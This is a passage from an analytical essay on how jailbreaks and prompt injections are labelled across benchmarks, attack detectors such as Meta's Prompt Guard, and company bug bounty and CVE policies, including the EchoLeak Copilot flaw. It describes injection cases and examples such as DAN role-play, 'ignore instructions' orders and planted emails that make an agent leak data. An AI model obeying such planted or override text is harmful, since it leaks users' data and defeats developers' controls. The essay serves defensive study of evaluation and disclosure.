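Ease of scoring doesn't explain why there is more research on jailbreaks either, because injections are often easier to score. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that four of five injection benchmarks rely mainly on fixed yes-or-no checks of what the agent did, while jailbreak researchers still disagree about how to judge responses. But injection tests can be harder to build. A jailbreak test can be one sentence sent to a chatbot, whereas the AgentDojo researchers had to create inboxes, bank accounts and more than 70 tools, and write a separate check for each task. That extra work could have held back research on injection under any definition.

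### AttackEval and the meaning of success

Wang (2026), in *AttackEval*, uses "prompt injection" in almost the opposite way from Iyer and colleagues. The imagined target is an assistant whose system prompt limits it to questions about email. The attacker is the assistant's user, and the 250 attacks, 25 in each of ten categories, are messages the user might type. The user might, for example, tell the model that it is DAN, appeal to its sympathy or present a request as fiction. Iyer and colleagues would call most of these jailbreaking. Wang counts them as injections because the developer has limited the assistant's task. This fits the override usage as long as the user is trying to get past that limit.

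The same message can therefore be correctly labelled a jailbreak in one dataset and an injection in another. Scores are hard to compare even when they share a name. Wang reports that disguised text, such as an encoded instruction, succeeds 76% of the time against the strongest defence, while InjecAgent reports that attacks on GPT-4 succeed 24% of the time. Both figures are attack success rates for "prompt injection", but they differ in attacker, channel and judge.

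The benchmarks differ most in how they judge success. In AttackEval, an attack succeeds if it gets through a filter, whether or not a model would then obey it. Wang states that the target is a rule-based simulation. With no defence, every category scores 100% because nothing stops the message. AttackEval also reports results for models of different strength, but in the three categories that Wang discusses, the results for the strongest class of model match those for the strongest filter: 76% for disguised text, 24% for direct commands and 12% for assigned personas. The model results should not be taken as measurements of commercial models.

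The most striking figure, 97.6% for disguised text combined with an emotional appeal, comes from a formula:

combined rate = P₁ + P₂ − P₁P₂ + ε

P₁ and P₂ are the success rates of the two techniques alone. The first three terms give the chance that at least one succeeds if they are independent, and ε is a bonus for techniques that complement each other. With rates of 76% and 44%, those terms give 86.6%. The other 11 percentage points are the bonus, which Wang sets between 4 and 14 points. The formula also assumes that a combined attack succeeds if either technique would have succeeded alone, but a filter might catch a disguised message because of the emotional appeal attached to it.

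These problems have little to do with vocabulary. Wang could have called the same 250 messages jailbreaks and scored them the same way. The definition led Wang to test a user attacking an email assistant, but the simulated target and the formula were separate choices, and they limit what readers can conclude from the scores more than the definition does.

### Benchmarks that test both kinds

Several recent benchmarks cover more than one category. *ClawSafety* (2026) describes Agent Security Bench (2025) as covering direct injection, indirect injection and the poisoning of an agent's memory. MobileSafetyBench, which is slightly older, tests agents that operate phones, and 50 of its 250 tasks involve indirect injection. OpenAgentSafety gives agents real tools in 356 tasks with several kinds of danger.

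Such breadth helps show whether an agent is safe overall, but a single score may not show why it failed. Nguyen and colleagues criticize OpenAgentSafety and similar benchmarks for mixing indirect injection with other failures, which they say prevents anyone from tracing a weakness to the channel that caused it. Their own benchmark records where each planted instruction came from. A mixed benchmark could also record this and report its results by channel.

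*SafeEvolve* (2026), a paper on making agents safer, instead uses separate benchmarks for the two dangers. AgentDojo and the more dynamic AgentDyn measure injection, and AgentHarm measures harmful requests from users. A developer can then see whether a defence helps against strangers, users or both. The three benchmarks together still leave out case 5, because each was built for one danger.

The scoring method doesn't have to follow the attack's name. *LITMUS* (2026) tests what it calls "behavioral jailbreaks" of agents that control a computer. Each of its 819 entries lists signs of success in what the agent writes, the kind of evidence HarmBench uses, and in what has changed on the machine, the kind AgentDojo uses. Checking both catches an agent that refuses in words and then does what the attacker wanted.

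Some papers give existing tests a different label. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) takes 2,000 harmful requests from the WildJailbreak dataset, in which language models had disguised the requests with known jailbreak tactics, and calls them "Harmful Injections". *Deep Research Agents Brings Deeper Harm* (2025) discusses AgentDojo under the heading "Jailbreak Benchmarks". The labels don't change the scores, and both papers name the datasets, so a specialist can see what they contain. But someone who reads only the labels could wrongly conclude that a defence tested on "Harmful Injections" protects an email assistant from instructions in strangers' emails, which the test did not include.

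## How mixed labels affect attack detectors

Companies use labelled attacks to train detectors, small programs that screen text before it reaches a language model. If the training data mix jailbreaks with injections, a detector sold as protection against one might miss the other. Some security companies say this already leaves customers exposed.

### From labelled examples to a filter

deepset, a company that makes tools for building language-model applications, published both an early detector and the data behind it. Its staff collected harmless requests and attacks, labelled them, and trained DeBERTa, a small model suited to sorting text, to predict the label. Their first detectors passed an attack if a harmless request accompanied it, so they added examples that join the two. They also translated many of the examples. Each translation stayed with its original in either the training set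 or the test set, since a detector tested on a translation of its own training data would look better than it is.

The finished detector gives each input *x* a score *s*(*x*) between 0 and 1, and the application blocks *x* if *s*(*x*) ≥ *t*, where *t* is a threshold that the developer chooses. Lowering *t* raises both the true positive rate (the share of attacks blocked) and the false positive rate (the share of harmless inputs blocked). The false positive rate matters a great deal because attacks are rare. If an application gets 10,000 messages a day and ten are attacks, a false positive rate of 1% means blocking about 100 harmless messages to stop at most ten attacks.

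Researchers often also report the AUC, which is the probability that a detector scores a random attack higher than a random harmless text. The AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so a detector can have an excellent AUC and still be unusable at the false positive rate a company can tolerate.

### What shares a label

A detector represents each label as a number, so what it learns depends on which texts share a label, not on the label's name. Renaming every "injection" a "jailbreak" would change nothing.

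The attacks in deepset's dataset include orders to ignore all instructions, but also a question about why Donald Trump was the best president, preceded by a "document" praising him. A larger dataset from the company Qualifire has 5,000 prompts, 40% of them attacks. Qualifire calls it a prompt injection benchmark but labels the attacks "jailbreak". HiddenLayer's *Evaluating Prompt Injection Datasets* describes these attacks as a mixture of injections and role-play jailbreaks. HiddenLayer, which makes its own detector, still recommends the dataset because few of the labels seem wrong. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) lists a collection named "prompt_injections" under jailbreak attacks.

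Developers train detectors on such mixtures. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) trained a detector on 15,666 examples of "prompt injection". About a third came from the HackAPrompt competition, where players tried to override a developer's prompt, and about a quarter came from datasets of instructions planted in other text. Another 15% came from collections of jailbreaks and forbidden questions. Cases 1, 2 and 4 could all get the same label in this training set.

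### Meta's Prompt Guard

Meta has released two versions of its free detector, Prompt Guard, with different labels. The first, from July 2024, sorts text into "benign", "injection" and "jailbreak". Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M* (2024) gives definitions of the two attacks that are close to Willison's.

The labels follow a different rule. Text is labeled "jailbreak" if it is an explicit attempt to override the system prompt or the model's training. Meta's example is a user who tells the model to ignore its instructions and reveal its system prompt (case 3). Willison would call this an injection. Text is labeled "injection" if it contains out-of-place commands or instructions addressed to a model, such as a line on a website asking the model to recommend one product over all others. Text that fits both labels is labeled "jailbreak."

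Meta separated the jailbreak and injection labels so that developers could filter user messages and third-party content differently. In Meta's sample code, the filter for user messages uses only the jailbreak score, because users are supposed to give the model instructions. The filter for web pages and tool outputs adds the two scores together. With this filter, a tool output reporting a successful login scored 0.02, and one containing an instruction to send the user to a certain site to reset a password scored 0.97.

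On unfamiliar data, this version caught 97.5% of jailbreaks and 71.4% of indirect injections. Part of this gap reflects different false positive rates, which were 3.9% in the jailbreak test and 1.0% in the injection test. A lower threshold would have caught more injections. The AUCs were almost equal, at 0.975 for jailbreaks and 0.966 for injections.

The second version, from April 2025, has only the labels "benign" and "malicious". According to *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, Meta dropped the "injection" label because detecting any text that might make a model follow unintended instructions was "too broad to be useful". Meta's current documentation, *Prompt Guard*, calls the change a simplification. Text now counts as malicious only if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not it is harmful.

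By that rule, the line recommending a product and the message about the password are both benign, although Meta had used them as examples of attacks nine months earlier. Meta still describes the new version as detecting both prompt injection and jailbreaks. A developer who read only that description might expect protection in case 4, where the stranger's email may contain only a polite request.

The new version did much better in Meta's tests. It caught 97.5% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1%, up from 21.2%. Meta credits a change in how training penalises errors, but it also changed the training data and how the detector splits up text, so the effect of merging the labels is unknown. On AgentDojo, where the attacks are in tool outputs, the new version prevented 81.2% of attacks, up from 67.6%, when the filter was allowed to reduce the agent's usefulness by 3%. Removing the "injection"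 label evidently didn't ruin protection against indirect injection in that test, though the result may not extend to attacks that don't openly try to override instructions.

### The same sentence from a user and a stranger

Pillar Security gives the example of an instruction to include the subject lines of the user's last ten messages in a reply. This is an ordinary request when the user gives it to an email assistant, but the same words in a stranger's email are an attempt to steal information.

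The same sentence can be a legitimate request when a user types it and an attack when a stranger plants it in content the model reads. A detector that reads only the sentence must give it the same score in both cases. If users type it 95 times and strangers plant it five times, the detector must either block all 95 legitimate requests or let through all five attacks. More training examples won't help, because the text is identical whoever wrote it.

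The first Prompt Guard dealt with this by using a different filter for each channel. But the channel doesn't determine the label either, because people often email each other requests. A manager's email asking for sales figures by Friday contains an instruction, but it is harmless because it is addressed to a person. Meta wrote in its code that the filter for outside content looks for embedded instructions, "malicious or benign". A filter that blocked all of them would also stop a lot of normal email, which may be part of what Meta meant by "too broad". To label such an email correctly, a detector would need information about whom the instruction addresses and what the user asked for.

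Pillar Security goes further and argues that an indirect injection often leaves no trace. A jailbreak has to overcome safety training, so it tends to contain role-play, encoded text or orders to ignore the rules. An indirect injection can contain a request that the model would normally carry out. This claim is plausible for carefully written attacks, and real attackers may take more care than the people who build datasets. But the injections in public datasets do leave traces. Fomin's detector, which uses the internal state of Llama 3.1 8B instead of the text alone, caught 66.7% of them and flagged 6.8% of harmless inputs.

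### Harmless sentences with suspicious words

A detector can also learn a shortcut from its training data. If "ignore" appears mostly in attacks, the detector may flag a programmer's question about whether to ignore a warning. Li and Liu built a test for this called NotInject. They listed words that rank much higher by frequency in attacks than in harmless text, then had GPT-4o mini and three people remove unsuitable ones. GPT-4o mini then wrote 339 harmless sentences, each containing one, two or three of the remaining words.

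Lakera's commercial detector let through 87.6% of these sentences, ProtectAI's free one 56.6%, Deepset's 5.3% and the first Prompt Guard 0.9%. Li and Liu compare these scores with 50% for random guessing, but a detector that blocked nothing would score 100%, so readers also need the share of attacks caught, which was 97.1% for Prompt Guard and 48.6% for ProtectAI's detector.

Prompt Guard's very low score may partly reflect a misunderstanding of its labels. Li and Liu show it classifying a harmless user sentence as an "injection", a label that Meta intended only for text from third parties. In another of their tests, it wrongly flagged 93% of ordinary user prompts, about what one would expect if it flagged every instruction to a model. Meta had measured a false positive rate of 3.9% on its unfamiliar jailbreak data. If Li and Liu counted the "injection" label as a detected attack, they used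 the term more broadly than Meta did, and this made Prompt Guard's published score much worse.

Mixed labels can't explain the whole problem, however. The 21.2% that Meta later reported for the first version means some harmless text scored very high even on a test of jailbreak detection. Deepset's detector, which has a single attack label, did almost as badly.

Li and Liu's remedy also suggests that individual words are a cause. They fed every token in the vocabulary to their trained detector one at a time and generated 1,000 harmless sentences containing the ones it flagged. They then retrained the detector with these sentences, without relabelling any attacks. It passed 87.3% of NotInject, up from 64.3%, and caught slightly more attacks than before. With 2,000 sentences, it passed 92.6% of NotInject but caught fewer attacks, 71.1% instead of 77.4%.

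### One detector on four tests

In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) trained several detectors on 694 prompts and tested them on familiar and unfamiliar data. The training data came from JailbreakBench, deepset's dataset and AdvBench, which consists of plain harmful requests. They repeated the training with three random selections of prompts. They also tested ProtectAI's detector without retraining it. The table gives the share of attacks caught at a false positive rate of 5%.

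| Attacks | Harmless texts | DeBERTa | Word-frequency model | ProtectAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sources as the training data | Same sources as the training data | 94% | 62% | 27% |
| Harmful requests from HarmBench | Ordinary instructions | 52% | 28% | 21% |
| Injections from another dataset | NotInject | 60% | 54% | 0.3% |
| Qualifire's injections and jailbreaks | Qualifire's harmless prompts | 29% | 15% | 33% |

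DeBERTa did best on the first three tests and ProtectAI on the last. Akinrele and Gowda conclude that a detector's quality depends on the test conditions, and that companies should choose one based on the attacks and false positive rate they expect. The figures support this, but they don't show how much of the variation comes from the kind of attack, because the attacks, harmless texts and writing style all change from one row to the next. Chance also affects the results. DeBERTa's 60% in the third row is an average over the three training runs, with a standard deviation of 37 percentage points.

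ProtectAI's detector does poorly in the second and third rows for different reasons. The attacks in the second row are harmful requests that need not try to override anything. The detector looks for injections, and in Fomin's tests it flagged none of the plain harmful requests. Its low score in the second row depends on the testers' decision to include such requests in a study of prompt injection. In the third row, the detector gives many of the harmless NotInject sentences high scores, so the threshold has to be extremely high to keep false positives at 5%, and almost every attack falls below it.

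### Training on one attack and testing on another

Some detectors catch most attacks of one kind but miss most attacks of another. Li and Liu compared results on two tests of "prompt injection", PINT and BIPIA. Lakera built PINT partly from public datasets and from a game in which players attack a model. BIPIA is a set of instructions planted in material such as emails and tables. The 2024 version of Lakera's own detector caught 96.4% of the attacks in PINT and 12.0% of those in BIPIA. ProtectAI's detector caught 88.5% and 8.7%, respectively.

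Fomin, who works for the agent-security company Zenity, tested more detectors on a larger collection. The figures are the percentage of each kind of input that each detector flagged.

| Detector | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Indirect injections | Password extraction | Harmless text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 36.7 | 48.5 | 37.3 | 100 | 0.4 |
| Llama Guard, Meta's filter for harmful content | 97.4 | 28.9 | 27.4 | 15.2 | 3.0 |
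| ProtectAI | 0 | 73.6 | 8.0 | 100 | 4.2 |
| deepset | 99.8 | 96.6 | over 99.9 | 100 | 82.4 |
| Fomin's detector | 69.7 | 71.2 | 66.7 | 79.2 | 6.8 |

Deepset's detector appears to handle everything only because it also flags most harmless text. ProtectAI's 8.0% on indirect injections is close to Li and Liu's 8.7%, but the two results are only partly independent because more than half of Fomin's indirect injections also come from BIPIA.

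The obvious explanation is that these detectors were trained on one kind of attack and can't recognise the other. Another possible explanation is dataset shift, in which a detector loses accuracy because new data differ from its training data in source, length or style. A detector trained on short typed messages might fail on long emails even if both contained the same attacks.

Fomin's main experiment uses 18 datasets with about 105,000 inputs. When Fomin trained and tested a detector on different examples from the same datasets, the AUC was 0.996. The AUC fell to 0.912 when Fomin left the test dataset out of training. Several datasets contain only attacks or only harmless text, so a detector can score well by recognising the dataset. A separate classifier could identify an input's dataset from the model's internal state with up to 96.6% accuracy.

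Fomin then left out all the datasets in a category at once, instead of one at a time. Accuracy fell only slightly on jailbreaks, from 70.8% to 69.8%, and on indirect injections, from 62.3% to 61.6%, but it fell from 71.1% to 44.6% on harmful requests. The differences between datasets in the same category were larger. With one dataset left out at a time, the detector caught 98.9% of the indirect injections in InjecAgent and 63.1% of those in BIPIA. On this evidence, an unfamiliar dataset is harder for the detector than an unfamiliar type of attack.

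The mixed datasets weaken this experiment. Fomin left out the "jailbreak" category, but Qualifire's dataset and others containing jailbreaks stayed in the training data under the heading "mixed", so the detector had still seen jailbreaks. The result for indirect injections is more informative, because the mixed datasets seem to consist mostly of typed prompts. But Fomin's figures for the same detector on indirect injections range from 62.3% to 68.2% across tables, so a difference of less than one point means little.

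The experiment also used a detector trained on a wide range of attacks, so leaving out one kind still kept several others in the training data. It doesn't show how well a detector trained only on jailbreaks would recognise injections. It doesn't account for ProtectAI's drop from 73.6% on jailbreaks to 8.0% on indirect injections either. That drop is about 66 points, while the widest gap between datasets of one type for Fomin's main detector was 48 points, between AdvBench and HarmBench.

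### The vendors' claim

Pillar Security warns that a filter built for jailbreaks may completely miss an indirect injection, and vice versa. In tests, ProtectAI's detector and the 2024 version of Lakera's missed about nine in ten planted instructions, which supports the first claim for those two products. There is less evidence that filters built for indirect injection miss jailbreaks, because none of the detectors tested was built only for indirect injection.

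The company also claims that confusion over the terms leads security teams to choose the wrong defences. It offers no measurements or examples of this, and it sells services for finding and closing gaps in defences. A detector can miss indirect injections for reasons unrelated to terminology, such as a shortage of suitable training data or an attack that can't be recognised from the text alone.

The mixed labels could plausibly mislead a buyer. Lakera's *Evaluation Datasets* recommends public data for testing its product, now sold as Check Point AI Guardrails. The type "Prompt Injection" includes a set of 79 ChatGPT jailbreaks, another of 104 jailbreaks, and a collection of 21,318 prompts with jailbreak attempts on subjects such as drugs and fraud. A buyer who used only these would learn how the product handles case 1 and almost nothing about case 4. A careful buyer could notice this, because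 the purposes given beside the datasets mention jailbreaks.

Terminology has a more direct effect on detectors that work from written instructions. Fomin asked Llama 3.1 8B to judge whether inputs were malicious. With a general instruction, it caught 11.0% of indirect injections and flagged 1.4% of harmless inputs. When the instruction named indirect injection, it caught 23.5% and flagged only 0.5%. Three worked examples raised the detection rate to 46.0%, with 3.5% of harmless inputs flagged. Telling the model to act as a security analyst raised the detection rate to 93.0%, but the model also flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails in BIPIA.

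## Which reports count as vulnerabilities

Someone who finds a way past a model's defences can report it privately to the company responsible, as Preamble did in 2022. Whether the company then fixes the flaw, pays the finder or informs the public depends partly on whether it considers the flaw a vulnerability. Companies' rules for this decision often use the terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection", so disagreement over what those terms mean could change the outcome.

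### From a report to a public record

Many companies run a *bug bounty*, a programme that pays outsiders for reports of security flaws. The finder explains how to reproduce the flaw and often picks a category for it from a list. The company's staff decide whether the flaw is in scope, meaning the programme covers that kind of flaw in that product. They also try to reproduce it and assign a severity, which affects the reward and how urgently engineers work on a fix.

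After confirming a flaw, the company may publish a record of it under a *CVE* (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, which identifies that one flaw. The record usually also includes a *CWE* (Common Weakness Enumeration) number, which identifies a general class of weakness. SQL injection has a CWE number, and each SQL injection flaw in a particular product can get its own CVE number. Microsoft and Amazon issue CVE numbers for their own products, so they choose the class and wording of those records themselves.

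A report refused at one stage may still be accepted at another. Microsoft may fix a flaw and thank the finder publicly without paying, and a report that falls outside one programme may belong in another. "Out of scope" means only that a particular programme doesn't normally reward that kind of report.

Many AI companies have no rules on which reports count. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 96 had no public way to report a flaw. Only 48 mentioned AI in their policies on reporting flaws. A company may still fix AI flaws that its policy doesn't mention. The policy of Cursor, a coding tool, doesn't mention them, but its maker has fixed one that let an attacker run code through a prompt injection.

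### The rules of four companies

OpenAI runs one bounty for security flaws and another, opened on 25 March 2026, for safety problems that may not qualify as security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). The safety bounty accepts a third-party prompt injection if the attacker's text takes over a victim's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information. The attack must work at least half the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope, though OpenAI may consider an unlisted flaw if it leads directly to user harm and has a specific remedy.

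The 50% requirement excludes some dangerous attacks, whichever definition is used. If an email with injected instructions works 20% of the time and the attacker sends ten, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, assuming the attempts are independent. OpenAI presumably set the requirement so that its staff can reproduce what is reported.

Google changed its rules for vulnerability reports in October 2025. In the earlier version, Google (2023) accepted reports of prompt injections that victims can't see and that change their accounts or assets. It excluded jailbreaks, which it described as a way to generate forbidden or false content in one's own session. It accepted reports of system prompt extraction only if the prompt contained sensitive information.

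Google announced its new AI bug bounty programme on 6 October 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. News reports disagree about whether it covers prompt injection. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues as out of scope. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* includes prompt injections among the vulnerabilities covered, and gives the most serious category as attacks that change a victim's account or data "with a clear security impact".

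Google's examples of qualifying bugs help reconcile the two reports. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* mentions an injection that makes Google Home unlock a door and another that sends a summary of someone's email to the attacker. Google apparently pays for injections that harm a victim, but not for those that only change what the model writes. Even so, a finder who relied on SecurityWeek's summary might not report case 4, the email that extracts private data. Google said the scope of its AI rewards "wasn't always clear", which was part of the reason it introduced the new rules.

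Microsoft (2023) announced a severity scale for AI flaws in August 2023. In the current, undated version, Microsoft defines prompt injection as injecting instructions that produce unintended output "resulting in a specific security impact". It rates an injection "critical" if it leaks another user's data, or acts with that user's privileges, without the victim doing anything, and "important", one level lower, if the victim has to click on something. Microsoft gives harmful content no severity rating and decides only whether to investigate it.

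Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, last revised on 7 April 2026, sets the bounty rules for the consumer version of Copilot. It excludes prompt injections that have no security impact on anyone but the attacker, attempts to extract the system prompt, and content issues. Prompt injection is in a category that pays up to $8,000, while information disclosure pays up to $12,000. An injection that leaks data could fit both categories, but the choice shouldn't matter because Microsoft pays the highest award a report qualifies for.

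Anthropic runs its security bounty on HackerOne, a platform that manages such programmes for many companies. The policy it published there on 7 May 2026 covers flaws in infrastructure and code. It excludes "issues related to model content and responses", including jailbreaks, and gives an email address for reporting them. It doesn't mention prompt injection. Anthropic welcomes reports of ways to make Claude Code, its coding agent, run commands without the required permission, but warns that it may close many of these reports as duplicates while it works on a broader fix.

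### Three attacks under each programme

The table shows how these rules apply to case 1 (a user talks a chatbot into producing forbidden content), case 3 (a user gets an application to reveal its system prompt) and case 4.

| Programme | Case 1 | Case 3 | Case 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI safety bounty, March 2026 | Out | Unclear; accepts leaks of OpenAI's "proprietary information" | In, if it works at least half the time |
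| Google AI bounty, October 2025 | Out | Under the 2023 rules, in only if the prompt contains sensitive information | In |
| Microsoft Copilot bounty, April 2026 | Out | Out | In |
| Anthropic security bounty, May 2026 | Out | Out, as a model response | Unclear |

All four programmes exclude case 1. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic exclude jailbreaks by name. Microsoft's rules don't use the word, but they exclude both content issues and injections that affect only the attacker, so case 1 would earn no bounty from Microsoft whether it was called a jailbreak or a direct injection.

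The programmes differ on case 3 because the companies disagree about whether a system prompt is secret. Under Google's 2023 rules, extracting a prompt would count as a vulnerability if the prompt contained a password, but not if it only asked for a friendly tone. Microsoft counts extracting another user's messages as a vulnerability, but not extracting a system prompt. These rules depend on what leaked and whose it was, so it makes no difference whether the finder calls the attack an injection or a jailbreak.

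In case 4, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all look for harm to the victim. The finder's choice of words is most likely to matter at Anthropic. The finder could describe the same event as Claude obeying an email, which sounds like an issue with the model's responses, or as private data leaving an account without its owner's permission, which sounds like a security flaw. Anthropic's staff have discretion over the exclusions, so the wording would do harm only if they applied the rule literally.

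Case 5, in which a web page makes a model produce forbidden content, is harder to classify. It has an outside attacker and an innocent victim, as in case 4, but produces the kind of result that bounties exclude. OpenAI requires a harmful action or a leak, and text shown to a user may be neither. Microsoft's severity table includes injections that only influence the model's output, but Microsoft assesses harmful content separately and doesn't assign it a severity.

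Companies may still consider a report sent to the wrong programme. OpenAI's safety and security teams can pass reports to each other, and Microsoft reviews out-of-scope submissions case by case.

### Names and effects across the industry

Piao and colleagues counted how often companies' policies accept or exclude particular kinds of AI flaw. These are some of their results.

| Flaw named in the policy | Accept | Exclude |
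|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised data access | 9 | 0 |
| Failure of authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Piao and colleagues observe that companies usually accept flaws described by the security goal they violate, and more often exclude flaws described by a "buzzword" such as "jailbreak". The wording may influence what companies accept, but companies that cared only about victims would make much the same decisions, because most attacks called jailbreaks affect only the attacker's own session, whereas unauthorised data access has a victim by definition. Microsoft's rules support this second explanation, since they exclude case 1 without using the word "jailbreak". The numbers are also small, with 14 mentions of prompt injection and 11 of jailbreaking.

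Companies that accept reports of AI flaws generally pay at least as much for them as for other flaws. Of 33 bounties with public prices for AI flaws, 20 used the same scale as for other flaws, nine paid more than for most traditional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less.

The study's history of these policies is less reliable. It dates a note by the work-management software company Asana on prompt injection to March 2020 in one place and June 2020 in another. Willison didn't coin the term until September 2022, so the note is probably later than either date.

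### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, closely resembles case 4. The assistant can read an organisation's files and messages, and text from an outsider could make it disclose them without the victim clicking on anything. The research group Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft's security response centre, according to SOC Prime's *CVE-2025-32711 Vulnerability*, and named the technique "LLM Scope Violation".

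Microsoft reserved a CVE number on 9 April 2025 and published the record on 11 June. The official text, copied in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), describes the flaw as an information disclosure vulnerability in its title and attributes it to "Ai command injection" in its description. It doesn't contain the words "prompt injection". Aim Labs, Microsoft and most researchers would therefore each have used a different name for the attack.

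The unusual name doesn't seem to have affected how Microsoft handled the report. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, with a score of 9.3 out of 10, and lists an official fix. The US National Vulnerability Database, which NIST runs, gave it 7.5. Both used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which combines how easy a flaw is to exploit with how much damage it can do. They agreed on ease of exploitation, at 3.9, because the attack works over a network and requires neither an account nor any action by the victim. They disagreed about the damage:

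NVD: 3.9 + 3.6 = 7.5

Microsoft: 1.08 × (3.9 + 4.7) = 9.3

The factor of 1.08 applies when a flaw in one component lets an attacker affect something that another component is supposed to protect. Microsoft judged that EchoLeak did this, and the database's scorers judged that it did not. Microsoft also counted a small risk that the attacker could alter data. The difference in scores comes from these two judgements, and calling the flaw "prompt injection" would not have changed either.

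Microsoft was less sure of the class. On 20 February 2026 it changed the class from CWE-77, command injection, to CWE-74, which covers many kinds of injection, according to the change log in yack.one's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, still lists CWE-77. The full name of CWE-74 refers to a failure to neutralise "special elements", such as the quotation marks that can end a piece of data in SQL. An email in plain English can mislead a model without special elements, so the broader class isn't an exact fit either.

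People who find similar flaws can't always claim a reward through the product's own bounty program. Microsoft ran one for Microsoft 365 Copilot from 17 February to 18 March 2026, open only to participants in a hacking event.

### The official class for prompt injection

When Microsoft reserved EchoLeak's number, the CWE list already had a more specific class, *CWE-1427*, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting". MITRE, the non-profit organisation that maintains the list, added the class on 19 November 2024 and last updated it on 30 April 2026, according to CVE Find's *CWE-1427 Detail* (2024).

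MITRE defines the weakness as building prompts from external data in a way that stops the model from distinguishing users' input from the developer's directives. This is close to the override usage, in which an injection displaces instructions that the model should have followed. MITRE's definition covers cases 2 and 3 but not cases 1 and 6, which have no developer directives. Case 4 fits the definition less well, because the email comes from a stranger and the instruction it displaces may be the user's. But the entry's notes refer more generally to trusted and untrusted input, which covers the email.

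MITRE gives "prompt injection" as an alternative term for CWE-1427, which is a fault in a product. But according to MITRE's note, as GCVE reproduces it, the term describes the attack of modifying prompts, "whether due to this weakness or other weaknesses". Prompt injection is therefore an attack that may exploit CWE-1427 or a different fault.

Companies don't always distinguish a model's failure to recognise injected instructions from a fault in the software around it. In August 2026 Amazon published a record, copied by GCVE, of a flaw in a set of tools for building agents. A prompt injection could make an agent run commands without the human approval that the software was supposed to require. Amazon classed the flaw as CWE-1427, which covers prompt injection, but the missing approval was a fault in ordinary software. Amazon could fix it in a new version without making the model any better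 at recognising injected instructions. Another analyst might have classed it as faulty access control.

GitLab, which hosts software projects, also uses the class. GCVE's *CWE-1427* lists GitLab's February 2025 record of a flaw that let an attacker extract a private discussion "using prompt injection". The result was much like EchoLeak's, but the two records have different classes and share no name for the attack. A search for "prompt injection" or CWE-1427 will find GitLab's flaw but not Microsoft's.

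Here the choice of words changes a document and any count based on it, which meets the second condition of the test for distortion. Such omissions may be a small part of why few injection incidents are recorded. The third condition would be met only if someone had made a worse decision because of an incomplete count. Analysts can reduce the problem by also searching for affected products and for phrases such as "AI command injection".

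Another weakness of CWE-1427's name is that "improper neutralization" implies that a developer could neutralise the input properly. But MITRE acknowledges in its longer description, reproduced in Inventive HQ's *CWE-1427*, that a model often cannot tell which instructions are malicious.

### Flaws that no patch can remove

According to *The hardest AI security problems* (Constantin, 2026), the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has since 11 September 2026 required manufacturers to warn their national response team within 24 hours about a vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send a fuller notification within 72 hours. Penalties can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, and the rest of the Act applies from 11 December 2027.

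The duty depends on whether attackers are exploiting a vulnerability, so the lack of a patch shouldn't exempt a company. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw in a product that a cyber threat can exploit, and a model's tendency to follow a stranger's instructions is at least a susceptibility. The Act also requires a final report once a corrective or mitigating measure is available. A company can mitigate an injection even if the model still follows injected instructions, for instance by preventing an assistant from sending data out. On this reading, the duty covers an unpatchable injection once someone has used it maliciously.

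It is less clear which product contains the flaw. Constantin points out that the Act governs products, not how a company deploys an agent. Suppose a business gives an agent access to its whole inbox and permission to email anyone, and a stranger exploits this. The model's maker could say that it sold a working product and the business granted too much access. It can also be unclear whether the Act applies to an online service, because it covers remote processing that a product needs to work but not every service on the web.

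Regulators would also have to decide what counts as one vulnerability. If a model's inability to separate instructions from data counts as a single permanent vulnerability, one report might cover years of attacks. If each route to a victim's data counts separately, the manufacturer would have to report each one that attackers use. CVE records follow the second approach. EchoLeak, for example, has its own number, although it depends on a weakness that many products share.

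EchoLeak would probably not have triggered the duty even if the Act had applied in 2025. Its record lists no known exploitation, and researchers who test a flaw and report it aren't malicious attackers.

### Why companies exclude jailbreaks

The difficulty of fixing flaws is also one reason the companies keep jailbreaks out of their main bounties. In a statement quoted by Piao and colleagues, OpenAI argues that a model's safety problems are not separate vulnerabilities that it can fix directly. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* similarly distinguishes a security vulnerability, which needs a fix, from an "abuse risk", which is often inherent in a useful feature. For an abuse risk, Google aims to prevent large-scale exploitation and doesn't necessarily remove the feature.

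Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gives more practical reasons against paying for jailbreaks. Jailbreaks usually affect only the user's own session, which makes their impact hard to assess. Google rewards the first person to report a flaw, but it is hard to say when two jailbreaks are the same. There may also be infinitely many jailbreaks, so a company could keep paying for them without making its model noticeably safer.

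The impact on victims explains better than difficulty of repair why companies exclude jailbreaks and accept injections. Case 4 harms a customer, while case 1 gives the user what they wanted. Difficulty of repair can't by itself explain the policy, because developers may never be able to fix prompt injection completely either.

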